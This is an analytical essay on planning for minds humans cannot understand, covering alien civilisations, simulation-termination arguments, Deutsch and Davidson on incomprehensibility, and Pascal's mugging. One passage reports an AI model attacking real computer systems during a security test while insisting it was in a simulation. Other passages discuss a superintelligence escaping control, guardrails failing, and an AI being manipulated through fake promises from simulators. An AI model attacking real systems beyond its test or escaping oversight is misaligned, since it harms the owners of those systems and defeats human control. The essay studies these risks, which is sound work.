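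Hanson and colleagues propose that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly transform the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe. Nothing like us can arise inside their territory, so civilisations like ours appear early or not at all. To estimate how often loud civilisations arise, they assume that the present is a typical time for one to start. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. Slowly expanding ones would look large in our sky by now, whereas very fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. On these assumptions, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

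That estimate relies heavily on a single data point, the date of our own appearance, and on the assumption that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the second assumption. It accepts that loud galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, since an infrared survey found no obvious case of a civilisation turning most of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat. But civilisations might expand without leaving such traces. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility, and if the changes are subtle, they expect slower expansion and long circular arcs in the sky at the borders of alien territory. Quiet neighbours could be closer than the loud ones in the main estimate, and we would have less warning.

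Designers who release an AI that founds colonies can't count on correcting it later, so they have reason to address this problem now, even though it is two hundred million years away. Olson's result implies that most colonies of a fast-spreading AI could never report back, so nobody at home could respond to what they met. The AI's policy towards aliens, its rate of expansion and its willingness to withdraw would have to be right at departure, or the AI would have to be able to work them out itself.

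The economist Naudé argues that any advanced alien civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, a machine as broadly capable as humans, and that it could threaten our existence. He recommends developing our own AI faster as a precaution. This recommendation does badly on the test. If the meeting is 200 million years away, finishing ten years sooner lengthens our preparation by one part in 20 million, and rushing makes accidents on Earth more likely whether or not aliens exist. Naudé also suggests more research into the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in such a large universe. This is much easier to defend, because the research is inexpensive and could help designers work out which row of the table applies to them.

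Other civilisations also affect how much our own expansion is worth. If they would settle the galaxies we left empty, human extinction would be a smaller loss than if we were alone. Preventing extinction would then matter less relative to making sure that any AI we send out has good goals. This change in priorities is large only if aliens would create about as much value as our descendants, and nobody knows whether they would.

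### Can a weaker AI prove that a stronger one is safe?

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes an "Ambassador" probe whose AI would handle first contact for humanity. The paper suggests that people publicly debate and agree on the AI's rules before launch. The rules might forbid it to harm the aliens or reveal Earth's location, and the probe might also hide the direction it came from. Like the shelter, these precautions would limit the damage if the aliens turned out to be hostile.

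Hein and Baxter doubt that a probe and an alien would cooperate, because there are so many possible goals that the two are very unlikely to share the same ones. They conclude that a meeting between one probe and one alien would be competitive. That conclusion depends on their counting any game in which the players have different goals as competitive. Players with different goals can still both gain, as a buyer and a seller can from a sale.

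*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, that hostile civilisations should be rare. Any civilisation able to attack another star must have survived for a long time, so it must care about its own survival. Cooperating with its neighbours would help protect it against the occasional aggressor, and civilisations around different stars have no common resources to fight over. But a civilisation that cares about survival might also strike first. And if civilisations expand until their borders touch, as in Hanson and colleagues' model, they do have resources to fight over.

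Hein and Baxter also argue that the probe could never prove that its dealings with a more capable alien AI were safe. They generously suppose that it has the alien program's entire code, perhaps because the aliens transmitted it. Let *X* be the statement "the alien program is safe". The probe runs a program called ProofSeeker, which searches through all possible proofs and halts only if it finds a valid proof of *X*. Let *L*(*X*) be the statement "if ProofSeeker halts, then *X*". To prove *L*(*X*) would be to prove that the search can be trusted about *X*. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that this is possible only if the probe can prove *X* itself:

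$$\text{if } \vdash L(X), \text{ then } \vdash X$$

where ⊢ means "the probe can prove". Hein and Baxter then say that the probe can't prove *X*, because its powers of deduction are weaker than the alien program's. So it can't prove *L*(*X*) either. They conclude that whatever the probe does, it can't prove that the alien will react safely.

The argument depends on Löb's theorem less than it seems to. Its main claim, that a weaker program can't prove a stronger one safe, is an assumption and isn't derived from the theorem. The claim is also false in some cases. A chess program may play far better than anyone who inspects its code, but if its last step checks every move against the rules, an inspector can still prove that it will never make an illegal move. An older result, Rice's theorem, does show that no method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way,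 and this holds even when the checker is more capable than the program. A probe therefore can't have a method that works on every alien program, but it might be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

The argument also assumes that someone can define "safe" precisely enough for a proof and that the alien runs the code it sends. A deceptive alien could send a harmless program and run a different one, so a valid proof about the first program would not show that the alien is safe. Such deception is a more serious problem for the probe than Löb's theorem.

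A lack of proof isn't evidence of danger, since nobody can prove that their neighbours are safe either. Hein and Baxter accept that a meeting might go well even if the two sides have different values, and suggest that empathy could help the two sides understand each other. A probe without a guarantee is in the same position as the planner deciding on the shelter. It can observe before making contact, withdraw if necessary, and send home a record of the encounter that later probes could learn from.

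### Simulators who watch and respond

Simulators who watch us are within our causal reach, although they seem to be a purer case of one-way influence because nobody inside a simulation could touch their computer. If they also respond to what they see, our choices help cause what they do. Premise 2 of the argument for ignoring them then doesn't apply.

Saad lists several reasons simulators might shut down a simulation. It might use too much computing power, contain too much suffering, or stop being interesting. Its inhabitants might discover that they are simulated, or, if it is a game, someone might win. The reason most relevant to AI designers is that simulators might fear that a superintelligence could escape the simulation. They might then end the simulation when its inhabitants built a superintelligence or came close. If such simulators exist, delaying superintelligence is a better choice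 than it would otherwise be, so they pass the test. Simulators who wanted to watch a superintelligence emerge would give us the opposite incentive.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, try to work out which kind of simulation we would be in. They argue that simulations that need few resources outnumber those that need many, and that simulations of the first artificial general intelligence, or of global catastrophes, are probably common. Most of these would end once they had modelled the event. They conclude that nearly all the likely kinds would end within a few hundred years, the exception being simulations run to bring the dead back to life.

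If Turchin and colleagues are right, and the simulation ends on schedule whatever we do, this should affect our plans only by favouring projects that produce results soon. If it ends when advanced AI arrives, we could make it last longer by delaying AI. But they also argue that our simulators are more likely to be aliens than our descendants. That makes the simulation's purpose much harder to guess, and their timetable depends on such guesses.

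Saad points out that seeing many advanced civilisations would reassure us, because we would know that none of them had triggered a shutdown. We see none, so we lack that reassurance. Hanson and colleagues' model implies that many exist where we can't yet see them, but this may not hold if our universe is simulated. Simulators could save a great deal of computing power by simulating only one inhabited planet and making the rest of the universe look real, in which case no other civilisation in our universe would have tested the limits.

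### Greene's argument that we could cause our own termination

Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that running detailed simulations of our ancestors, or doing experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation, could lead simulators to end our world.

If we live in a simulation, running simulations of our own could be dangerous, because all our computing ultimately takes place on the simulators' computer. If they run billions of simulated histories, and people in each history start running billions of their own, the demand on that computer could grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a program that gets stuck in a loop or exhausts its resources, and the simulators might do the same to our simulation.

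Simulators could modify the simulation instead, for example by changing its physics so that the simulated computers failed. Greene thinks this would often defeat the purpose. He expects many simulators would be researchers studying how history might have gone, for example to learn what caused the First World War. They would need many runs with slightly different starting conditions, and a run in which the laws of physics suddenly changed would be useless to them.

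Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it too. When she finishes the program, Margaret realises that she might be one of the simulated Margarets. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

| | Margaret is the original | Margaret is in a simulation |
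|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

All the Margarets have the same reasons, so they will probably make the same decision. If she decides to run a million simulations, about a million simulated Margarets are probably making that decision along with the original, so her chance of being the original is about one in a million. The expected value of running the program is then almost −1. If she decides not to run it, the original probably decided the same, in which case there are no simulations and she is the original. Greene concludes that she shouldn't run the program, and that she probably had no good reason to write it.

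This reasoning treats Margaret's decision as evidence about where she is. Causal decision theory, which says to choose an act based on what it would cause, may give her no stable answer. The more she expects to run the program, the more likely it is that running it would kill her, and the more she expects not to run it, the safer running it looks.

Humanity's position differs from hers in that we don't know whether our simulators would end a nested simulation. They might allow a few levels of nesting, or move us somewhere pleasant afterwards. Greene replies that such hopes are too speculative to rely on when the stakes are so high. He thinks scientists accept a general rule against running an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He argues that if physicists had found even a 0.001 percent chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, only extreme benefits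 that they couldn't get more safely would have justified running it.

Greene also considers the objection that his reasoning would forbid population growth and space travel, since these would presumably also increase the computing power needed to simulate our world. He answers that they require a limited and predictable amount of extra computation, whereas nested simulations multiply. That difference is real, but simulators short of computing power could run our world more slowly instead of terminating it, and nobody inside would notice. The simulators would have to wait longer for their results, so this would help only if they were patient and the nesting eventually stopped.

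Greene argues against testing whether we live in a simulation, for reasons that don't depend on how much computing power the simulation needs. The physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage have suggested that if space is a grid inside a computer, the grid might leave a trace in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares looking for this trace to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn very little from finding nothing, since a good simulation might have no visible flaws. Finding the trace would confirm that we live in a simulation, but it might also lead the simulators to end it. People who learned that their world was simulated might behave differently from people in an unsimulated one, which would spoil the data for anyone using the simulation to study history.

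Philosophical discussion of simulations doesn't carry the same risk, because people would discuss them in an unsimulated world too. Turchin and colleagues likewise think that undeniable glitches could lead to termination but philosophical speculation could not. They also describe a test that has already taken place, though in Greene's terms we learned very little from it. Radiation sometimes flips bits in a computer's memory. If the radiation came from the simulators' world, moving a simulated computer underground would make no difference. The error rate fell significantly in a shielded bunker, so the errors evidently come from radiation in our own world.

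### How well does the argument survive its critics?

Critics of Greene's case against experiments have given a series of replies, each meant to work even if the earlier ones fail.

Greene supposes that simulators want to know what would happen in an unsimulated world because they live in one. One reply is that they may live in a simulation themselves. Suppose there are three levels of reality, counting the unsimulated "basement", and we are equally likely to be on either of the two simulated levels. Then the chance that our simulators live in the basement is only one in two. With eleven levels, it is one in ten. Simulators who suspected that they too were in a simulation would be very interested in what happens to a society that finds out it is in one. They might even end simulations whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to find out.

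The simulators may care only about ordinary history, but critics reply that discovering we live in a simulation would hardly change that history. People would still have to deal with jobs, wars and a changing climate. Greene himself agrees that trees and hands would still be real, and that we would only have learned something surprising about what they are made of. Billions of people already believe that some agent created the world, and they carry on with their lives.

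Even if the discovery did change history, the same changes could happen in an unsimulated world if a faulty experiment convinced everybody there that they lived in a simulation. Historians who wanted to know what would happen next could find out by watching us. The critics also consider whether a successful experiment might crash the software or change the simulated laws of physics, but they see no reason to think it more likely to do so than any other unusual event.

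The last reply is about precaution. Someone might say that even a remote chance of termination is reason enough not to do the experiment. But there is also a remote chance that the simulators will end our world if we don't do it, because they are waiting for the result. A rule that forbids any action with a remote chance of catastrophe would therefore forbid both doing the experiment and not doing it. (Whether opposite possibilities like these really cancel out is a separate problem.)

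These replies don't refute Greene's claims that the harm of termination would far outweigh the benefit of the knowledge, and that some simulators might study alternative histories. His weakest premise is that the discovery would spoil the simulators' data. The reply about faulty experiments is especially damaging to it, because that reply works even if the simulators live in the basement and the discovery changes history a great deal. The reply that people would carry on as before is less secure, because nobody has seen how a society reacts to proof that it lives in a simulation, and most religious believers grew up with the idea of a creator rather than discovering it.

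Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward. His stakes are finite, so the probabilities matter. A planner might think there is a one in three chance that we live in a simulation, a one in ten chance that such a simulation is historical research, a one in ten chance that the researchers would end it after a discovery, and a one in 1,000 chance that the experiment would make the discovery. The risk of termination would then be one in 300,000, or about 0.0003 percent, which is below the 0.001 percent that Greene uses as an example. If the experiment had a one in 100 chance of success, the risk would be about 0.003 percent, which is above it. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The replies lower the estimated chance that the researchers would end the simulation, and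 the precautionary reply adds an opposing risk to weigh against whatever risk remains.

Greene's warning about running our own simulations is harder to dismiss, because simulators could run short of computing power whatever their interests. If nesting simulations takes little computing power, there may be many levels. Our simulators are then probably simulated themselves, and running our own simulations is fairly safe. If nesting takes a lot of computing power, there are few levels, our simulators are more likely to be unsimulated, and running our own simulations is more dangerous. The reply about simulated simulators is therefore strongest when nesting is least dangerous. The reply about faulty experiments doesn't depend on how much computing power nesting takes, which is another reason to think that experiments are less risky than huge simulations.

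### Simulations that we might build

Saad thinks there is an over 90 percent chance that people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress. By "large" he means modelling at least tens of thousands of minds, which needn't be conscious. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if progress continues.

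Such simulations could add to the risk of shutdown directly, by using computing power. They could also be evidence that we live in a simulation ourselves. Bostrom's argument leaves open whether civilisations like ours ever run many simulations of people like themselves. If we ran many, we would know that at least one civilisation does, which would make it more likely that we are simulated.

What happens in the simulations also affects how worried we should be about catastrophe. Suppose we simulated 1,000 civilisations like ours to study catastrophes, and 900 of them ended early. If other civilisations do similar research, many people in our position live in worlds that will end early, and we should be more worried that ours is one of them. Saad therefore warns against studying catastrophes by simulating conscious minds like ours that face them. He also discusses "salvation simulations", whose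 inhabitants are safe from catastrophe although their evidence suggests otherwise. If we were going to run many of these, we would have some reason to think that we were in one.

Running salvation simulations wouldn't cause us to be in one, however, because we either already are or aren't. Whether such good news is a reason to run them is a question for decision theory. Saad argues that even people who think only causal effects matter should give some weight to the opposite view, because they might be wrong. He also points out that salvation simulations can't give us much reassurance about catastrophes that would happen before we could build them, because if we succeed in building them, we will already know that we survived those catastrophes.

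AI safety research could raise this problem. *A few thoughts on a Friendly AGI* suggests testing AI designs by simulating simpler worlds whose inhabitants are likely to invent powerful AI, then studying what goes wrong. The post adds that our world might be such a test. Researchers would have more reason to suspect this if they built thousands of these worlds and filled them with conscious people like us.

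Saad suggests running only simulations whose inhabitants are not conscious. Bostrom's argument is based on the number of people with experiences like ours, so unconscious inhabitants would not make it more likely that we live in a simulation. However, it is hard to tell whether simulated inhabitants are conscious. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is about a 40 percent chance that people will run them on a large scale without realising that the minds are conscious. But even if nobody is simulating us, researchers who test dangerous AI in simulated worlds have good reason to keep conscious beings out of them, because those beings would suffer whenever a test went badly.

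## Planning for a mind we cannot understand

Planners can prepare for a mind without understanding everything about it. What they can do depends on what they fail to understand, and the term *incomprehensible agent* covers at least four conditions:

| What we cannot do | Example | What planners can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Predict its moves | A chess program much stronger than we are | Predict the result, if they know its aim |
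| Follow its reasons | A winning move in Go that experts took for a mistake | Check the results, where checking is possible |
| Grasp its aims | The unknown builders of an alien machine | Work out what it would need for almost any aim |
| Detect it at all | Beings that our senses and instruments miss | Prepare for harm in general, whatever the cause |

These conditions can occur separately. An anthropologist might know exactly when a village will perform a ritual without knowing what the ritual is for.

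### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as smart as a much smarter character to work out exactly what that character would do.

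The same holds for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play just as well by making them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its moves without a computer's help. But the stronger they make it, the surer they can be that it will win.

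Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that a novice who believes Kasparov plays brilliantly can predict that he will beat a lesser grandmaster, but that this belief doesn't help the novice predict his moves. In a given position, the novice would guess the same move for either player, namely the best one the novice can see. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know the way can't predict which turns a friend will take, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

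Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that this forecast contains more than the novice's guesses about each move. On every turn, the novice assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random with those probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move that seemed unlikely probably has an advantage the novice missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

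The novice can forecast the result only because they know that Deep Blue is trying to win. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) points out that an artificial general intelligence might choose the most interesting continuation over the winning one, or invent a new game. A forecast that it would win could therefore be wrong, even if it played brilliantly.

An AI's designers are in the novice's position, except that they can influence the AI's aim. They don't need to foresee each action if they get the aim right, but with a wrong aim, a more capable AI is more likely to achieve something they never wanted.

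### When its reasons or aims are hidden

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) distinguishes two ways we can fail to understand an AI's reasons for a decision. The AI may be unable to explain the decision accurately, or it may give an accurate explanation that people can't follow.

The standard example of hidden reasons is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first dismissed AlphaGo's move as a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) uses the move to distinguish checking from understanding, since anyone can see who won a game without knowing how the winner did it. The paper argues that people will never understand a strategy that can't be broken into steps small enough for a human brain. Move 37 is weak evidence that such strategies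 exist, because experts later understood the point of it.

Planners can use a mind whose reasons are hidden if they can check its results quickly and its mistakes do little harm. The game of Go meets both conditions, but a fifty-year economic plan meets neither. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that institutions are already delegating judgement to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine. A fluent explanation from such a system may persuade people even if it is invalid.

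We may be able to work out what a mind needs even if its aims are hidden. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders were highly intelligent and wanted to move energy efficiently, even if we never learned what the energy was for. Almost any ambitious aim requires energy and materials, so planners can expect a powerful mind to seek them. But they can't infer how it would treat people who were not in its way.

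Physics also limits every mind, whatever its aims. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk, and even a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path any further.

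Planners have almost no information about a mind they can't detect. Vinding (2022) argues in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* that people can often find good strategies when they can't foresee outcomes, as chess players do. Food reserves and backup power would limit the damage from a hidden mind, just as they would after a volcanic eruption. But planners already have good reason to keep reserves, so the possibility of a hidden mind hardly changes the plan.

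### Can we infer how hidden minds would behave?

In *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, Rakić and Katić (2025) compare us to bugs and worms, which feel the effects of what humans do but don't perceive humans as humans perceive themselves. A bug can die under a shoe without any idea of what killed it. There may likewise be minds, near us or far away, that we can't perceive and whose actions might or might not affect us. Rakić and Katić propose this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, in which we see no aliens because our senses and concepts are too limited.

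They then classify these minds by how advanced their thinking and their morality are compared with ours:

| | Less moral than humans | More moral than humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Less intelligent than humans** | Extremely minor danger | No danger, and perhaps a good example |
| **More intelligent than humans** | The most serious danger | Either a danger or an opportunity |

Rakić and Katić argue that minds less intelligent than ours are unlikely to detect us and would find it hard to harm us. More intelligent but less moral minds might exploit us or enjoy hurting us. Minds that are both more intelligent and more moral would probably recognize our rights, much as humans have gradually extended moral concern to slaves, women and animals, but they might still sacrifice us if that served their interests. Rakić and Katić consider minds of this third kind the most likely, and conclude that hidden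 minds could be either an existential risk or an existential opportunity.

The insect analogy shows that something can affect us without our understanding it. It is much weaker evidence of how a hidden mind would behave, since humans poison some insects, breed others and ignore most. It also counts against the claim that less intelligent minds are nearly harmless, because mosquitoes find people and infect them with malaria without understanding what a person is.

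Rakić and Katić argue that more intelligent minds almost certainly exist because the universe may be close to infinite. The same reasoning would make all four combinations almost certain, and most of those minds would be past the event horizon. They give no comparable reason for their claim that the minds we might meet are both more intelligent and more moral. The reasons they list after it support a different claim, that scientific progress would make a bad outcome less likely.

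The deeper problem is that "more moral" is ambiguous. If these minds are more moral by standards we recognise, then we understand something important about their aims, and they are not fully incomprehensible. If they are more moral by standards we can't grasp, we can't infer whether they would protect us. Rakić and Katić mention in a footnote that aliens' values might be so different from ours that neither side could judge the other's. This undermines their suggestion that we might have a duty to accept our own extinction for the sake of morally superior beings, because we could not tell whether the beings were superior.

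Rakić and Katić advise investing in astronomy and astrobiology and enhancing human intelligence and morality. They think superior minds might be less inclined to harm beings closer to their own level. But such minds might instead see more capable humans as rivals, and we have no adequate grounds for judging which is more likely. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. The case for astrobiology is stronger, since it could help us detect minds we have not yet detected. But Rakić and Katić accept that some minds would probably stay hidden no matter how much we advanced.

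### Davidson on untranslatable minds

Some philosophers doubt that a mind beyond all understanding is a coherent idea. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues against the view that people might organise experience through concepts too different from ours to translate.

Suppose we meet beings who make elaborate noises, none of which we can translate. To count the noises as speech, we would have to credit the beings with detailed beliefs and intentions, which we could hardly know without interpreting some of what they said. Davidson considers the reply that a chain of translators might lead us to an alien language. We can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. If the Saturnian told us so, we would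 have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

Davidson rejects the alternative that the aliens' beliefs are mostly true but untranslatable, because he thinks we cannot understand truth in another language apart from translation. For example, to say what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white, which translates the sentence.

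Partial failures of translation are easier to make sense of, but only against a background of agreement. Suppose a friend watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail by and admires the "yawl". Either the friend has mistaken one kind of boat for another, or they use the word differently than we do. We can ask which only because we agree on so much else. Davidson concludes that we could never have good reason to think that other beings' concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours.

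This conclusion is about what we could judge, and it may not settle what could exist. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, discusses a reply by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argues that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old can't grasp some truths that other adults can, so there could be beings who can grasp truths that we can't. Edward finds this intuitive but insufficient, because Nagel never answers Davidson's argument about truth and translation.

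Edward's own example avoids that argument. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The explanation uses only ideas the child has, such as "king" and "move", but the child can't follow it and never will. Superior beings might likewise say things we could translate word for word and still not understand. So even if Davidson is right about translation, there could still be minds whose reasons we can't understand.

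Davidson also limits his interpreter to evidence from behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that interpreters of an artificial neural network can also use its internal structure and activity. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using such evidence to look for "xeno-representations", distinctions that a language model uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. A candidate would be a pattern of activity that researchers can find repeatedly and that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, but that no human label fits well.

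If researchers found such a pattern, they would have evidence of a concept they couldn't translate, which would be hard to reconcile with Davidson's conclusion. One example, hypothetical like the others so far, is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Overturned expectation" roughly describes all three. A defender of Davidson could say that researchers who worked out the pattern's exact boundaries would simply have learned a new concept.

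Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If a network's internal state can vary continuously, its states have more possible properties than any language has finite descriptions. But they acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that the argument doesn't show that a network uses any of the indescribable ones. A real network also has only finitely many states. If it has *N* states, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible properties, and each has a finite description, although most descriptions would be far too long to use.

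### Deutsch on universal explainers

Deutsch argues that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can. All thinking is computation, and a universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Brains are universal in this sense, so minds differ only in speed and memory, which technology can equalise. He therefore rejects the worry that advanced AIs would be to us as we are to insects.

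The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things that we can't, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch calling such a limit "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". That seems hasty, because an explanation could exist even if humans can't grasp it, and chimpanzees' inability to learn physics has no supernatural cause.

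Commenters on the post object that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. One says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. Deutsch only partly answers this objection. He agrees with Einstein that a person with a pencil is cleverer than the person alone, but the whole system of person and tools may be what understands.

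People also differ widely in what they seem able to learn. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asks whether the fifth or so of American adults who can't total a bank deposit slip could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, they could if they acquired the necessary knowledge and culture. His answer is consistent with his theory but hard to test, because he can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of the right background or motivation.

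The best evidence for Deutsch's optimism comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game without human examples. They looked for patterns in its network that influenced its plans and contained information missing from human games, then turned them into puzzles. In one position, where most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side, AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters became better at finding such moves after studying AlphaZero's choices.

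The experiment shows that some superhuman knowledge is learnable, at least by four of the best players in the world. It can't show that all such knowledge is learnable, because Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts they had first managed to teach to another AI. The grandmasters would not have seen any concept that was too difficult to teach to that AI.

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, planners may have to act before they understand. If an AI based a decision on 10<sup>15</sup> elementary steps, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 million years to check them all. Better tools would shorten this, but the AI could use them too. Deutsch himself says that, without running an artificial general intelligence, nobody can prove what it will never think. His argument gives planners hope of eventually understanding such a mind, but no way to predict it now.

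### The superintelligence that humans build

A superintelligence built on Earth might be as hard to understand as an alien one. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that early results in 2023 convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. Current systems are already hard to understand. Pierucci and colleagues describe an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a security test. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Clearer evidence did not reliably stop it. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote.

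The makers of such a system can still change it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems (Fortune, 2026). Researchers can also alter a model without fully understanding it. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, removing a single direction in a model's internal activity made it refuse far fewer requests, and adding that direction made it refuse more. The same method could work on a pattern that nobody could name.

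Developers can influence how understandable an AI system is. When researchers took AI agents that used human language and trained them to succeed at a shared task, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language unless extra training constraints prevented it. We could not shape an alien mind this way, but designers who value readable reasoning in an AI can train for it, perhaps with some loss of performance.

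The argument for ignoring what we cannot affect therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that humans build. Its second premise is that whatever lies beyond our causal reach is the same whichever option we take, but this AI would be different if its makers trained it differently. Suppose two designs perform equally well, but the team can check the reasoning of only one. If hidden bad aims would destroy 1,000 units of value, and checking cuts their probability from 2 percent to 1 percent, the checkable design is worth 10 units more in expectation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that knowing we don't understand an AI may itself be useful. A team that can't tell what a system is aiming at has a reason to delay its release or give it less control.

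The makers of a superintelligence may not keep their influence over it. *Automation Without Understanding* doubts that guardrails written by weaker minds could constrain it permanently. If it escaped control, it could become a case of one-way influence. Decisions made before its release would then matter more, because they might be the last to have any effect.

We have more reason to be careful about what we build if we can affect it but can't understand it, whereas being unable to affect something removes one reason to plan for it. Designers who treat "cannot understand" and "cannot affect" as one condition would ignore this AI along with a galaxy past the event horizon, which we cannot affect.

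## Tiny probabilities and possibilities we cannot assess

The argument for ignoring what we cannot affect doesn't cover simulators, because they may respond to what they see. A planner might still leave them out because we know too little about what they want for them to give us a reason to prefer one plan over another. This reasoning applies to any incomprehensible agents that can affect us, whether or not we can affect them. It has a long history in the debate over Pascal's wager.

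### Many gods and many simulators

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people who don't know whether God exists should try to believe. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose little. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so believing is the better bet even if God is very improbable. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* adds the "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying skeptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. This is the *many-gods objection*, that for each being that rewards an act, another may punish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests that the rival could be machines instead of a god, which give people infinite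 pleasure whatever they believe.

If every option carries some chance of an infinite reward, every option has the same infinite expected value, and the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this goes too far. If an urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one, a lottery ticket that wins if you draw black is obviously better than one that wins if you draw white. This is true even if the prize is infinite happiness and both tickets therefore have infinite expected value. Duncan suggests treating the prize as an enormous finite number, so that probabilities matter again.

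Suppose an AI lab could put a greeting to the simulators in its system's code, at a cost of 50 units of value. Some simulators might enjoy the greeting and reward us with a billion units. Others might think it spoils their experiment and take a billion away. If each kind has a probability of 1.0 in a million, the expected reward and the expected punishment are both 1,000. They cancel, and the lab should save its 50 units. But if the friendly kind has a probability of 1.1 in a million, the expected reward is 1,100, and the greeting gains 100 before costs. In general, if the reward has probability *p*, the punishment has probability *q*, the stake is *H* and the cost is *c*, the act is worthwhile when

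$$(p - q)\,H > c$$

Here, any gap above 0.05 in a million is enough. With a stake of a trillion, a gap above 0.00005 in a million would be enough. The cancellation therefore works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal, and nobody can estimate the preferences of simulators that precisely.

Duncan concludes that the many-gods objection succeeds only in a more modest form. We don't know that the rival gods are equally probable, but we have no good reason to judge one more probable than the other, so we can't use the wager to decide what to do. Being unable to compare two probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. A bonus of 51 units for including the greeting would settle the matter if the lab knew the probabilities were equal, but not if it can't compare them, because the greeting might then be worth 100, minus 100 or something far outside that range.

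### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Cancellation is even less plausible when somebody makes a specific promise. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward, produced by magic. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. He offers a reward worth ten quadrillion wallets, so handing yours over is worth ten wallets in expectation. If you lower your estimate, he raises his offer. Some other magician may reward people who keep their wallets, but only this one has made you a promise, and his promise is at least slight evidence. Any user could manipulate an AI that reasoned this way by claiming to speak for the simulators and promising a large enough reward.

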